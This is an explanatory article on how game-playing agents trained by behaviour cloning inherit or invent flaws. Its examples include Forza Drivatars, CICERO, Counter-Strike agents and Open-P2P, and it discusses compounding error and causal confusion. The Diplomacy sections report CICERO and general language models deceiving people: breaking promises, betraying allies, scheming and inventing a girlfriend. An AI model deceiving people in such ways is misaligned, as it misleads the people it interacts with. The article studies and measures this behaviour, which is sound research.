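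ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI* quotes Greenawalt as saying that players cut corners and that the Drivatars learned how and where to do it. This may not have been an exploit, because Greenawalt was describing fast, clean drivers, who may have been taking a tight line through the bend. Leaving the track to shorten the lap is an exploit if the game doesn't penalize it.

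The studio, Turn 10, expected trouble, and Greenawalt said that the game would not record people driving backwards or spinning in circles. Such a ban works only for misbehaviour that somebody has anticipated. Dexerto's *Forza Developers Reveal How They Make Super Realistic AI Drivers* reports that the cars showed "weird inaccuracies" when the system moved online and began to learn from far more people, so the developers had to sort and refine the data.

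Ten years later, Turn 10 stopped training Drivatars on players' driving. Creative director Chris Esaki said that the team had "ripped it all out" for the 2023 Forza Motorsport, according to GamerMatters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive* (2023). He explained that reckless players' Drivatars copied their crashes, so everyone else ended up racing against unsafe drivers. The earlier games had needed a setting to limit the cars' aggression.

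This comes close to a documented inherited flaw, because the developers saw the behaviour in both the players and the cars. But they published no measurements, and they replaced the whole system instead of retraining it on cleaner driving. Some of the collisions may also have had another cause, since Greenawalt blamed many of them on players who cut in front of a Drivatar and braked hard.

Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) describes the replacement cars, whose racing lines came from thousands of simulated laps. In traffic, they still hit each other and ran off the track. The studio responded with a system that gives each car several lines to choose from. Since cars that don't copy players also crash, crashing alone is weak evidence of copying.

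In May 2026, players of Forza Horizon 6 complained about Bowie Knife99, a Drivatar that rammed them and chased them through the woods. Gould, in *Forza Horizon 6 players are being terrorised*, says that many Drivatars take their names from players, developers and other well-known accounts, which is not the same as copying how those people drive. Game Industry Library's *How Forza Rebuilt Their Drivatar AI System* says that the game's cars use no human driving data, but this is an unsigned summary. None of these accounts identifies a person whose driving matches. Without evidence that the car learned from recordings of such a person, there is no good reason to say that the ramming was copied from a human.

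There is even less public evidence about the large game-playing models of 2025 and 2026. The clearest case of a copied habit is NitroGen's idling, and even that may be partly a copying error. Some of its training videos probably contain speedrunners' glitches, but a table of success rates wouldn't show whether it had copied any. Well-documented cases of cloned agents learning to sabotage teammates are also hard to find. The Counter-Strike agent, at least, reliably distinguished teammates from enemies.

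### Exploits that agents find for themselves

Reinforcement learning agents can find exploits without any human example, so game studios can use them to test games at low cost. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents to reach goals in small test levels and used them to look for bugs. A common bug is a missing collision mesh. The mesh is an invisible shape that makes a wall or other object solid, and without it a player can walk through the wall or hide inside the object.

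By the end of training, the agents took nearly optimal routes to their goals. They also reached places where nobody expected a player to go. A human tester may never try to walk through a wall because they know it is supposed to be solid. The paper argues that agents are better at finding exploits because they lack assumptions about how the designers meant the game to be played. In one level, the researchers mapped where agents ran out of time, which showed where a player could get trapped.

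A clone can copy only exploits that appear in the recordings, and it tends to use them about as often as the recorded players did. A reward-trained agent can discover exploits that no player has used, and training then pushes it to use them more often as long as they increase its reward.

Tricks copied from recordings and tricks learned from a reward also need different remedies. Removing the recordings that contain a trick should make a clone use it less. A reward-trained agent will stop only if the designers fix the bug or change the reward, and the reward can be hard to write. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line* explains that the company's Gran Turismo racing agent could detect that it had touched another car but not whether it was to blame. How aggressively it drove depended on the reward, its own skill and the opponents it trained against. An agent that rams its rivals could therefore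 have learned to do so from reckless drivers or from a reward that made ramming worthwhile, and its driving might look the same in both cases.

### Why a copied exploit can look like skill

An agent's score doesn't show how the agent achieved it. Suppose a racing game has a gap in a fence that saves three seconds a lap, and players drive through it in 300 of 1,000 recorded laps. Lap times are spread evenly between 90 and 100 seconds without the shortcut, and between 87 and 97 with it. A clone that uses the gap as often as the players did will average 94.1 seconds, against 95 for a clone trained only on laps without the shortcut, so the clone that cheats will look like the better driver to anyone who sees only the lap times.

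Choosing demonstrations by score makes this worse. If the developers keep only the fastest 100 laps, they will keep all 90 laps under 90 seconds, every one of which used the gap. About three of the remaining ten will have used it too, so the shortcut's share of the training data rises from 30% to 93%. An agent that always takes its most probable route would go from never using the gap to using it every lap.

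Measuring how closely the agent resembles people doesn't help either, because players also drove through the gap. If the agent does the same, a map of where it goes will match theirs more closely.

Researchers can test whether an agent copied the shortcut by repairing the fence and running the agent again without retraining it. An agent that was fast because it drove well should lose little time, but one that copied the shortcut may drive into the fence because the players in its recordings went that way.

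## Do agents copy players' abuse and deceit?

Insults are common in recorded game chat. Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2025), in *GameTox*, labelled 42,963 English chat lines from the tank battle game World of Tanks and classed 19% as toxic. Insults made up 14% of all lines, hate and harassment 0.6%, and threats 0.1%. The team removed duplicate lines first, so a repeated line counts only once. Players don't report all of the abuse. Yang and Grenon-Godbout (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, describe a detector that flagged 82.1% of the players reported for their chat, and some toxic players nobody had reported.

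Most agents trained on gameplay can't copy players' abuse or deceit because they have no way to type. Maia can only choose a chess move, and NitroGen can only work a gamepad. CICERO is the best-documented exception.

### How CICERO learned to negotiate

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 cities and regions called supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Taking a defended territory usually requires support from another unit, so players need allies, but no one has to keep their promises.

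For *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues obtained records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversations, totalling 12.9 million messages. They further trained a language model that had already learned from internet text to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board and the sender's rating. This is behaviour cloning with messages in place of moves. During play, they set the rating to the highest of five bands so that the model would imitate better players.

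Some of those messages were lies. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed a separate set of 12 games in which players had marked 842 of their own 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. At that rate, the webDiplomacy corpus would contain about 630,000 lies.

CICERO combines imitation with planning. A planning program predicts what the other players will do and chooses CICERO's moves, and the language model then writes messages to fit the plan. Training the language model to do this required examples of messages paired with the plans behind them, which the game records didn't contain.

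### Training an honest agent on liars' messages

The simplest solution, pairing each message with the moves that the players then made, would teach a model to copy players' lies. Suppose Germany promises to support France into Belgium and then takes Belgium itself. A model trained on this pair would learn that a player who plans to take Belgium should promise it to France.

Bakhtin and colleagues instead paired each message with the moves it seemed to promise:

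1. They trained a second model to predict players' moves from the board and the conversation, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest.
2. For each message in the corpus, they gave this model the conversation up to that point. They then added invented messages in which both players said they had entered their orders, so that the model would predict moves as if the two had reached an agreement.
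3. They attached the predicted moves to the message as a label and trained the language model to produce the message from the label.
4. During games, the planning program supplied the moves that CICERO currently intended to make, and the language model wrote a message to match.

Germany's message would now carry the label "Germany supports France into Belgium". The lie stays in the training data, but as an example of how to offer support that a player plans to give.

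The team had no record of who had lied, so they estimated it from how other players would be likely to respond. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives this score for each turn:

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

Here $M$ is a set of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn", $D_t$ is the conversation during turn $t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the board at the start of the next turn. $P_{i \to j}$ is the probability a language model assigns to player $i$ sending complaint $m$ to player $j$. A high score means somebody would probably complain. The score probably misses lies that the victim never discovers.

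The researchers checked the labels against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The simplest version of the labelling model included the right moves 77% of the time, and the final version 97%. Only the last four points of that improvement came from leaving out suspected lies. Two expert players, who had both co-written the paper, then judged messages written for 126 game situations. They found that 83% of the messages written without the labels were consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 93% of those written using the labels.

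### What the filters removed and missed

CICERO generated several candidate messages and ran them through filters before sending one. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense and together rejected 53% of messages in the games against people. Another filter rejected messages that made CICERO's planned moves seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted the plan but also rejected 24% of the rest.

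Another filter estimated how each message would affect CICERO's expected score, partly to stop it from revealing an attack to the intended victim. This filter helps keep the agent's plans secret but doesn't enforce honesty. Even an agent that never makes a false statement can send friendly messages to a player while hiding its plan to invade them.

The team built a separate filter for offensive language, because ordinary toxicity detectors don't work in a game where "Let's attack France" is a normal message. They started with a public list of offensive words and added hostile phrases from the corpus. They also gave the model openings such as "He's such a..." and blocked the insults it produced. In a sample of about 1,300 unfiltered messages, the filter caught three or four (the supplement gives both numbers).

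The model rarely became abusive in a peaceful conversation, but the team could easily provoke it, so it had learned insults from the players or from its earlier training on internet text. The supplement doesn't report how many human messages the same filter would have caught, so we can't tell whether CICERO was politer than the players it copied. According to the supplement, the precautions prevented most bad behaviour but not all of it.

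CICERO overused "he" and "him", which could misgender other players. It probably did pick up this habit from the players in its training data. Of the pronouns the researchers searched for in the corpus, 75% were masculine and 1% feminine.

The corpus also held personal information, so webDiplomacy removed players' identities and automatically redacted personal details before sharing the data. The automatic method missed nothing when checked against 100 games redacted by hand. CICERO's designers also blocked messages containing email addresses, web links or common names.

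CICERO still sent messages about a personal life it didn't have, because players often chat about theirs. Its developers blocked about 100 words and phrases that tended to appear in such messages, including "timezone" and "previous game", but some messages got through. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) describe a game in which CICERO went offline for ten minutes and then told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They call this a bald-faced lie. But a person who writes such a message may well be telling the truth. CICERO's message was false because a program sent it, so it is more a copying error than an inherited flaw.

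### How an honest message becomes a betrayal

CICERO recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. Suppose it is playing France and promises England that it will stay out of the English Channel. Germany then offers to help it attack England, and the plan changes. The promise was honest when CICERO made it, but England is now relying on a plan that CICERO has dropped. Nothing in the system requires CICERO to send a correction, and the filter that protects its plans may block one.

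CICERO chooses its final move $a$ to maximise

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

Here $u(a)$ is the expected final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, given what CICERO predicts the others will do. $\tau(a)$ is the estimated probability that a human player would make this move after the same conversation. A promise directly affects the choice only by raising $\tau$ for the promised move, because people are more likely to make a move they have promised.

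That gives promises fairly little weight. Suppose people in CICERO's position would keep the promise 90% of the time and make a particular treacherous attack 1% of the time. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln(90), or about 0.0135. CICERO will attack if doing so raises its expected score by more than that. For comparison, an average player scores about 0.143. If people made the attack 10% of the time, a gain of about 0.007 would be enough. So the players' dishonesty can still influence CICERO's moves, despite the work on its messages.

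CICERO's promises about later turns were less closely connected to its plan, because the planning program supplied moves only for the current turn. A model that imitated human players supplied the moves for later turns.

### Was CICERO honest?

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had achieved this by controlling its dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

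Park and colleagues dispute this, and also one developer's public statement that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. In their main example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help defend the area. Once England trusted the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because CICERO had arranged the betrayal before it made the promise.

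The example is good evidence against the "never" claim, at least if we judge CICERO by what it did. CICERO's design suggests how this could have happened without a plan to deceive. The promise may have concerned a later turn, for which CICERO imitated people. Another possible explanation is that each player's conversation with CICERO ran on a separate machine in these fast games, and according to the supplement, messages could lag behind what CICERO had discussed with others. England would have been no better off in either case. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which doesn't require an intention to deceive.

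Their examples show that CICERO deceived people, but not how often. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and CICERO playing the remaining countries. They used software to extract the moves each message promised, then compared those moves with the sender's final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises | Rate |
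|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to another copy of CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to another person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this count, CICERO broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to each other. The count is rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were actual broken promises, and the software missed 29% of the broken promises in the test sample. It also couldn't detect when a player betrayed a general alliance, because it checked only promises about particular moves.

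The players had the opposite impression. They marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, but only 7.1% of the messages from other people. They knew that a program was playing, which may have made them suspicious, and they were poor judges of honesty. Of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other, the recipients spotted five. People also lied more readily to CICERO. They marked 273 of their messages to it as lies, or 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. (The paper gives lower rates because it divides both numbers by all the messages that people sent.)

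"Largely honest" is therefore a fair description of CICERO's promises about particular moves, even though it sometimes betrayed its allies. How much of this deceit it learned from human players is harder to determine, because some betrayals could come from the planning program choosing moves to gain points. Researchers could test this by training a version on the players' actual moves, lies included, and comparing how often it and the original break their promises. The published tests don't include this comparison.

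Imitation also made the agent easy to deceive. In one test position, a purely imitative model playing England gave a 94% probability to sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The model then gave Belgium an 85% probability. Human players rarely send such thanks without a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a sign of one. According to the supplement, CICERO's planning removes this weakness.

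### Deceit without game records

More recent language models break promises in Diplomacy without being trained on the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave general-purpose models a written description of the board and let them negotiate. The models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another. In a separate test, the team told a model playing Turkey to win over six hostile players, all controlled by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The models may have learned betrayal from human writing, perhaps including articles about Diplomacy, or worked out from the rules that it helps a player win.

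Models also deceive in simpler games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in games where each player announces an action before choosing one. The study collected 20,428 cases in which a model announced one action and chose another. Removing liars from a set of game records would not prevent this kind of deceit.

Finding all the liars would also be hard. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) used CICERO's estimates of expected score to look for offers that were too good to be true. Their method estimates how much the recipient would gain if the offer were sincere, how much the recipient would lose if it were not, and how much the sender would gain from the deception. A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message. Among 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. It missed the other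 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the software could turn into specific moves.

### Abusive acts

Players can also abuse each other without typing, by shooting a teammate, blocking a doorway or deliberately losing a match. Players call this griefing. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, cite an estimate that one in four calls to game companies' support lines is about toxic players. Players seem to report words more often than acts. *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game* (2014), which covers more than 590,000 cases from the team game League of Legends, says that offensive language was the most common reason for a report in all three regions studied.

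A chat filter can remove players' messages from the recordings, but it leaves their actions. An agent trained on keyboard and mouse actions learns from a silent saboteur in the same way as from any other player. Harmful acts are also harder to label than messages, because a shot that hits a teammate may be an accident, and attacking an ally is a legal move in Diplomacy.

No published study appears to measure both how often players act abusively or deceitfully and how often a model trained on their games does the same. The closest is probably *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a collection of nearly 14,000 Minecraft recordings in which people carried out set tasks. One task was to build a house in a village without damaging the village. Human judges compared videos in pairs and rated a behaviour-cloned agent well below two human experts, though above an agent that acted at random.

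These ratings cover the whole performance, so they don't show how much damage the agent did. Even a count of the damage would be weak evidence that the agent had copied abuse from players, because the demonstrators were trying to follow the instructions. If the agent knocked down a wall, it was probably being clumsy rather than imitating a player.

A proper test would need recordings from ordinary public matches. In a shooter, researchers could compare how often players and the clone hit their teammates, but a clone with poor aim will hit more teammates by accident. They would therefore also need to train a second clone on the same amount of play without the deliberate team-killers, and see whether it hits teammates less often.

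## Which faults come from the copying itself?

A clone with poor aim may hit its teammates even if the players it learned from never did. Copying errors like this have several causes, some of which would remain even if those players had played perfectly.

### How small slips grow

Behaviour cloning trains a model only on situations that the demonstrators reached, but when the model plays, its own actions determine which situations it reaches next. If a cloned driver in a racing game drifts slightly to the left, it has few examples of what to do there, because the recorded drivers rarely got that close to the edge. It is then more likely to steer badly again and drift further, to where it has no examples at all, in a process researchers call compounding error.

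Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage. Suppose a game lasts $T$ steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step spent off the road. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Then

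$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the clone's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's. With an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 1,000² × 0.001, or 1,000. That is the worst result possible, since no step can cost more than 1, so here the bound guarantees nothing. If each slip cost only one step and didn't make others more likely, the extra cost would be $T\epsilon$, which is 1. An agent that acts 20 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds.

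The bound describes the worst case, but a simple example shows why errors can add up so fast. If the clone can never return to the road after its first slip, it will spend an average of about 5 steps off the road in a 100-step game and about 368 in a 1,000-step game. A game ten times as long therefore has about 75 times as many steps off the road.

Being able to recover makes a large difference. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $uT\epsilon$ on the extra loss, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong action adds at most 10 steps, the extra loss in the example is at most 10. But this bound requires the error rate to be 0.001 in the situations that the clone itself reaches, and plain behaviour cloning doesn't train on those.

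### When the quadratic cost disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the extra cost need not grow with the square of the game's length. Their result for a fixed number of recorded games has four conditions:

- The model trains with the logarithmic loss that behaviour cloning normally uses.
- The network is capable of representing the demonstrator's policy exactly.
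- It uses the same parameters at every step, as most modern networks do.
- The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation.

The clone's shortfall relative to the demonstrator then grows at most in proportion to the game's length. The proof considers whole games instead of single steps. Until the clone first departs from what the demonstrator would do, both face the same situations, so the demonstrator's games are enough to estimate how likely a departure is. That chance falls as more games are recorded and doesn't rise with the length of the game. A departure can ruin at most one whole game. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clones did no worse relative to their demonstrators when the task was longer, but those demonstrators were trained programs, not people.

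People break the last condition, because they don't always make the same move in the same position. Foster and colleagues found that when demonstrators vary like this, the number of games needed can again grow with the square of a game's length, unless mistakes are recoverable.

The second condition often fails too, because a network may receive less information than the player had. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners with only partial information in simulated movement tasks. Cloning hurt performance much more on longer tasks, and the paper suggests this was mainly because the learner could not represent the expert's policy, and less because it had too few examples.

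*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role in robotics with only 100 demonstrations and a smaller one with more. In theory, errors can grow even faster than quadratically. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that the error can double at every step for some smooth, predictable movements. Committing to several actions at a time slows this growth. Choosing five at once reduces the growth factor over 20 steps from about a million to about 1,300, ignoring constants. A policy that acts on slightly old observations gets the same benefit.

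### Letting people correct the learner

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's games.
2. Let the policy play, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering, and one lap gave about 1,000 examples. Recording more ordinary laps didn't reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15.

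In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. It had learned from a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it had no examples of what to do when standing right next to one. This is a clear copying error, because the planning program never got stuck. The DAgger policies reached the same spots during training and learned to get free.

Foster and colleagues prove that DAgger has no general advantage over plain cloning when their four conditions hold. The kart experiment probably violated the second condition, because its controller could only add up weighted pixel values from a tiny picture, which is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly.

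Large collections of human games may already contain many of the corrections that DAgger is designed to collect. StarCraft games involve thousands of decisions, so the machine learning researcher Irpan had not expected imitation to work there at all. Yet AlphaStar reached Gold, a middling rank, through imitation alone. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan suggests that records from players of many skill levels may show how to recover from a range of bad decisions. This explanation is plausible, but Irpan doesn't test it in the post.

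### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A clone can also learn to predict the demonstrator's actions from the wrong information, a fault called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts most of the recorded braking correctly. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A second model, trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden, drives well.

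De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in the Atari game Pong by printing the previous action on the screen. With this information, the clone predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored fewer points when it played. In a study they cite of driving in Grand Theft Auto V, a model that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove little more than half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

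Kanervisto and colleagues describe a similar problem in the shooter Doom. Firing the plasma gun produces a long blue flash, which appears in many frames where the player is holding the fire button. A clone can therefore learn to fire when it sees the flash, even though firing causes the flash.

A closely related fault is repeating the previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. If players hold each key for one second and the model acts 20 times a second, repeating the last action is correct 95% of the time. But a model that does only this will never press a new key. In *Pixels to Play* (2025), Yue, Green and colleagues saw something like this in a model trained on many games. It scored well on recorded play but played badly until they hid its past actions from it.

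A model whose past actions are hidden from it can't properly learn when to shift into gear before a race in Need for Speed. Players can shift at any point during the countdown, and a driver who hasn't yet shifted becomes more likely to do so as the start approaches.

De Haan and colleagues proposed training one network with different parts of its input hidden at random. They then used one of two methods to find out which parts it should use. They either let it play many times with different combinations hidden, favouring those that earned higher rewards, or asked an expert about situations where different combinations led to different actions. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked while playing to guide the network towards the parts of the input that mattered. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for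 one form of the problem works for another, except for the more demanding option of asking the expert during training.

### Missing sounds, slow reflexes and averaged paths

Players often react to things that are missing from the model's input. Suppose a Counter-Strike clone is trained on 1,000 frames of the same empty corridor, and in 50 of them the player hears footsteps and turns around. The clone gets no sound, so all the frames look alike, and the loss is lowest if it gives turning a probability of 5%. It will then turn around for no visible reason if it samples its actions, or never turn if it always takes the most probable one. This is why Pearce and Zhu muted the sound and covered the radar when they recorded their strong player.

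A hidden cause can also make causal confusion worse. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes models that come to rely on their own past behaviour in this way. In the corridor, players who had started turning had usually heard footsteps, so a model that remembers its actions may treat its own random turn as a sign of footsteps and keep turning.

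Human reaction time creates another mismatch. If an enemy flashes onto the screen for a twentieth of a second, the player may press fire after it has gone, and the recording pairs the shot with an empty screen. Kanervisto and colleagues tried to correct this by matching each action with an earlier frame. Moving actions back five frames, or 83 milliseconds, clearly raised clones' scores in three of five Atari games. It made little difference in Ms. Pac-Man, and scores in Video Pinball were highest with no shift.

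In a second set of Atari recordings, where the game waited for the player to act, a shift of only two frames worked best in two games. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend shifting human actions back by about 100 milliseconds. This also removes some of the players' natural delay, so designers who want a bot with human reflexes may need to add that delay back during play.

The midpoint error comes from the choice of loss function. Suppose half the players steer 30 degrees left around a pillar and the other half steer 30 degrees right. A model trained to minimise the squared difference between its angle and theirs has an average loss of 1,800 if it goes left or right, because it matches the players half the time and is 60 degrees off the other half. If it goes straight, it is always 30 degrees off, and its loss is only 900. The model therefore learns to drive into the pillar, although no player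 did.

Pearce and Zhu found that early versions of their Counter-Strike agent chose a point midway between two paths. They replaced the single number for horizontal mouse movement with 19 options, each with its own probability, so the agent could give high probabilities to both left and right without giving one to the middle.

Their agent still chose each key independently of the others. Suppose half the players step left and reload while the other half stand still and fire. An agent that independently chose each of these three actions half the time would reproduce one of the two human combinations in only a quarter of frames. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with diffusion models, which are best known for generating images but can also learn which actions go together. These models closely matched human play in a modern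 3D game.

### Can scale fix causal confusion?

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested whether more data and larger models help. For their project, Open-P2P, they collected more than 8,300 hours of play from over 40 games, or about 600 million frames with their recorded actions. Experienced players recorded the play and left out waiting periods. The team trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters, all of which can play in real time on a high-end home graphics card.

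The team also collected corrections using a method similar to DAgger. A person watched a trained model play, took over when it got stuck and handed control back once it was free. They trained later models on the person's actions but not on the model's own. Corrections made up less than 1% of the data, and the paper has no test of how much they helped.

Some of the worst errors came from differences between the training videos and the screen images during play, not from the players. The videos were compressed, while the screen images were not, and two programs shrank the images slightly differently. A person couldn't see the difference in the shrunken images, but it substantially changed the model's predictions. The team made the shrinking identical and randomly altered the training images so that small differences would affect the model less.

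To measure causal confusion, Yue and colleagues first built a toy version of the brake-light problem. A small network received five inputs: whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake had been on a moment earlier, and three random numbers. They compared how likely the network was to brake when there was only an obstacle with how likely it was to brake when there was only the earlier braking signal. Networks with more layers learned more quickly to respond to the obstacle. The simplest kind of network made no progress, although it could represent the right answer.

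For the full models, they measured how much the predictions depended on the screen:

$$\text{score} = \sum \mathrm{KL}\big(f(o,a)\,\|\,f(\tilde{o},a)\big)$$

Here $f(o,a)$ is the model's action probabilities given the frames $o$ and the past actions $a$. In $\tilde{o}$, each frame has a 50% chance of being replaced by one from another scene in the same game. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A model that only repeats past actions would score zero, because replacing frames leaves those actions unchanged.

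The score rose with the size of the model and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset (30 million frames). This is good evidence that larger models trained on more data rely less on past actions alone, but it doesn't show that they use the right part of the picture. A model that braked for a light on the dashboard could also score well, because the light is on the screen.

The larger models also tended to play better. The last column below averages the published scores from 18 runs of Doom and Quake, in which raters counted faults such as hitting walls, missing targets and standing idle.

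| Parameters | Lap time in a hovercraft game (seconds) | Hits made minus hits taken in a simple shooter | Faults per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.1 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| 300 million | 41.7 | 25.1 | 6.4 |
| 600 million | 38.1 | 26.5 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 | 26.6 | 4.2 |

The differences in the shooter are small compared with the variation between runs. Nearly half of the largest model's faults were collisions with walls. Most of these were probably copying errors, but the published scores cover only the models, so we don't know how often people would have hit the same walls.

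Scale also seems to have helped with the copycat problem. The 2025 model had to play without its past actions as input. The 2026 models could use theirs, and as a result they held keys down for more natural lengths of time. But the team had also added a separate small network to turn the main model's output into key presses and mouse movements, so more data was only part of the change.

Better prediction didn't guarantee better play. The team trained one 600-million-parameter model on public video with guessed actions, then on the labelled recordings, which were about a tenth as large. It predicted held-out human actions substantially better than the ordinary version, but raters didn't significantly prefer its play. In a Quake maze, models often failed to press all three buttons needed to open a door. Pressing a button takes very few frames, so missing one adds little to the loss even though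 it prevents the player from finishing.

More data can't fix every fault. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a robot controller that could predict part of the correct action perfectly by copying one of its inputs. Because this shortcut solved the training problem exactly, more examples would only have reinforced it.

### Scripted rescues in Counter-Strike

In a University of Maryland project, *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Liu, Zheng and Lin tried to supply examples of recovery without human help. They studied where Pearce and Zhu's agent got stuck and found that it was often facing a wall, a corner or the sky, usually in rarely visited areas next to busy ones. People almost never stare at a wall up close, so the recordings contained few examples of how to turn away.

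The team wrote a script that checked the colours of certain pixels. If the centre of the screen was sky blue, it moved the view down, and if the small map showed a wall ahead, it turned the agent. The script saved these moves as possible training data.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the adjustments did not significantly improve the agent's basic performance. With the script running, the agent's kills per minute rose only from 0.29 to 0.33 against easy bots. Against medium bots they rose from 0.03 to 0.44, a large relative gain but still far below the 2.38 scored by a person who didn't normally play games. The agent also performed far worse on their computer than in the original study, perhaps because the hardware differed.

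This is weak evidence against DAgger or Open-P2P's corrections, because a script performed the rescues instead of a skilled player. The team also did not test an agent trained on the saved moves, which they left to future work. Their results show only that turning a stuck agent around doesn't make it good at the rest of the game.

### Why better players may not help

Replacing the demonstrators with better ones should reduce inherited flaws. If a cloned driver brakes too late because the recorded drivers did, recordings of drivers who brake on time should help. They may not help a clone that brakes only when it sees its own brake light come on, because the light also comes on when good drivers brake. Better players also have human reflexes, hear sounds that the model can't, and pass a pillar sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the faults these cause may remain.

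Better demonstrators can make compounding error worse. The planning program in Super Mario Bros. played almost perfectly, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck. If Irpan is right about StarCraft, weaker players' games can be useful because they show how to recover from mistakes. A developer who keeps only the best games might remove the weaker players' bad habits but also the examples the clone needs to recover from its own mistakes.

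## Can choosing better games remove the flaws?

Developers who want a clone to play better than the average person in its data can change which examples it copies. The simplest way, called filtered behaviour cloning, is to keep only the good games. Another is to keep every game but label it with the player's rating or the result, then prompt the trained model with the best label. A third method, offline reinforcement learning, can estimate how much each individual action helped or hurt and train the model mainly on those that helped.

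### Why winning is a weak filter

Suppose 60% of the players of a two-player strategy game habitually attack too early. They win 48% of their games, and everyone else wins 53%. If all of them play equally often, 1,000 player records will contain 288 wins by players with the habit and 212 by players without it. Keeping only the winners' records discards half the data but lowers the share from players with the habit only from 60% to 57.6%. With or without this filter, a clone that always takes its most probable action will attack too early every time.

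Filtering by result works better on serious mistakes. In the example of the 100 chess players, suppose 10% of those who capture the pawn win, compared with 50% of those who make the safe move. The winners will then include 7 players who captured and 15 who didn't, so the capture's share falls from 70% to 32%, and the safe move becomes the most probable one.

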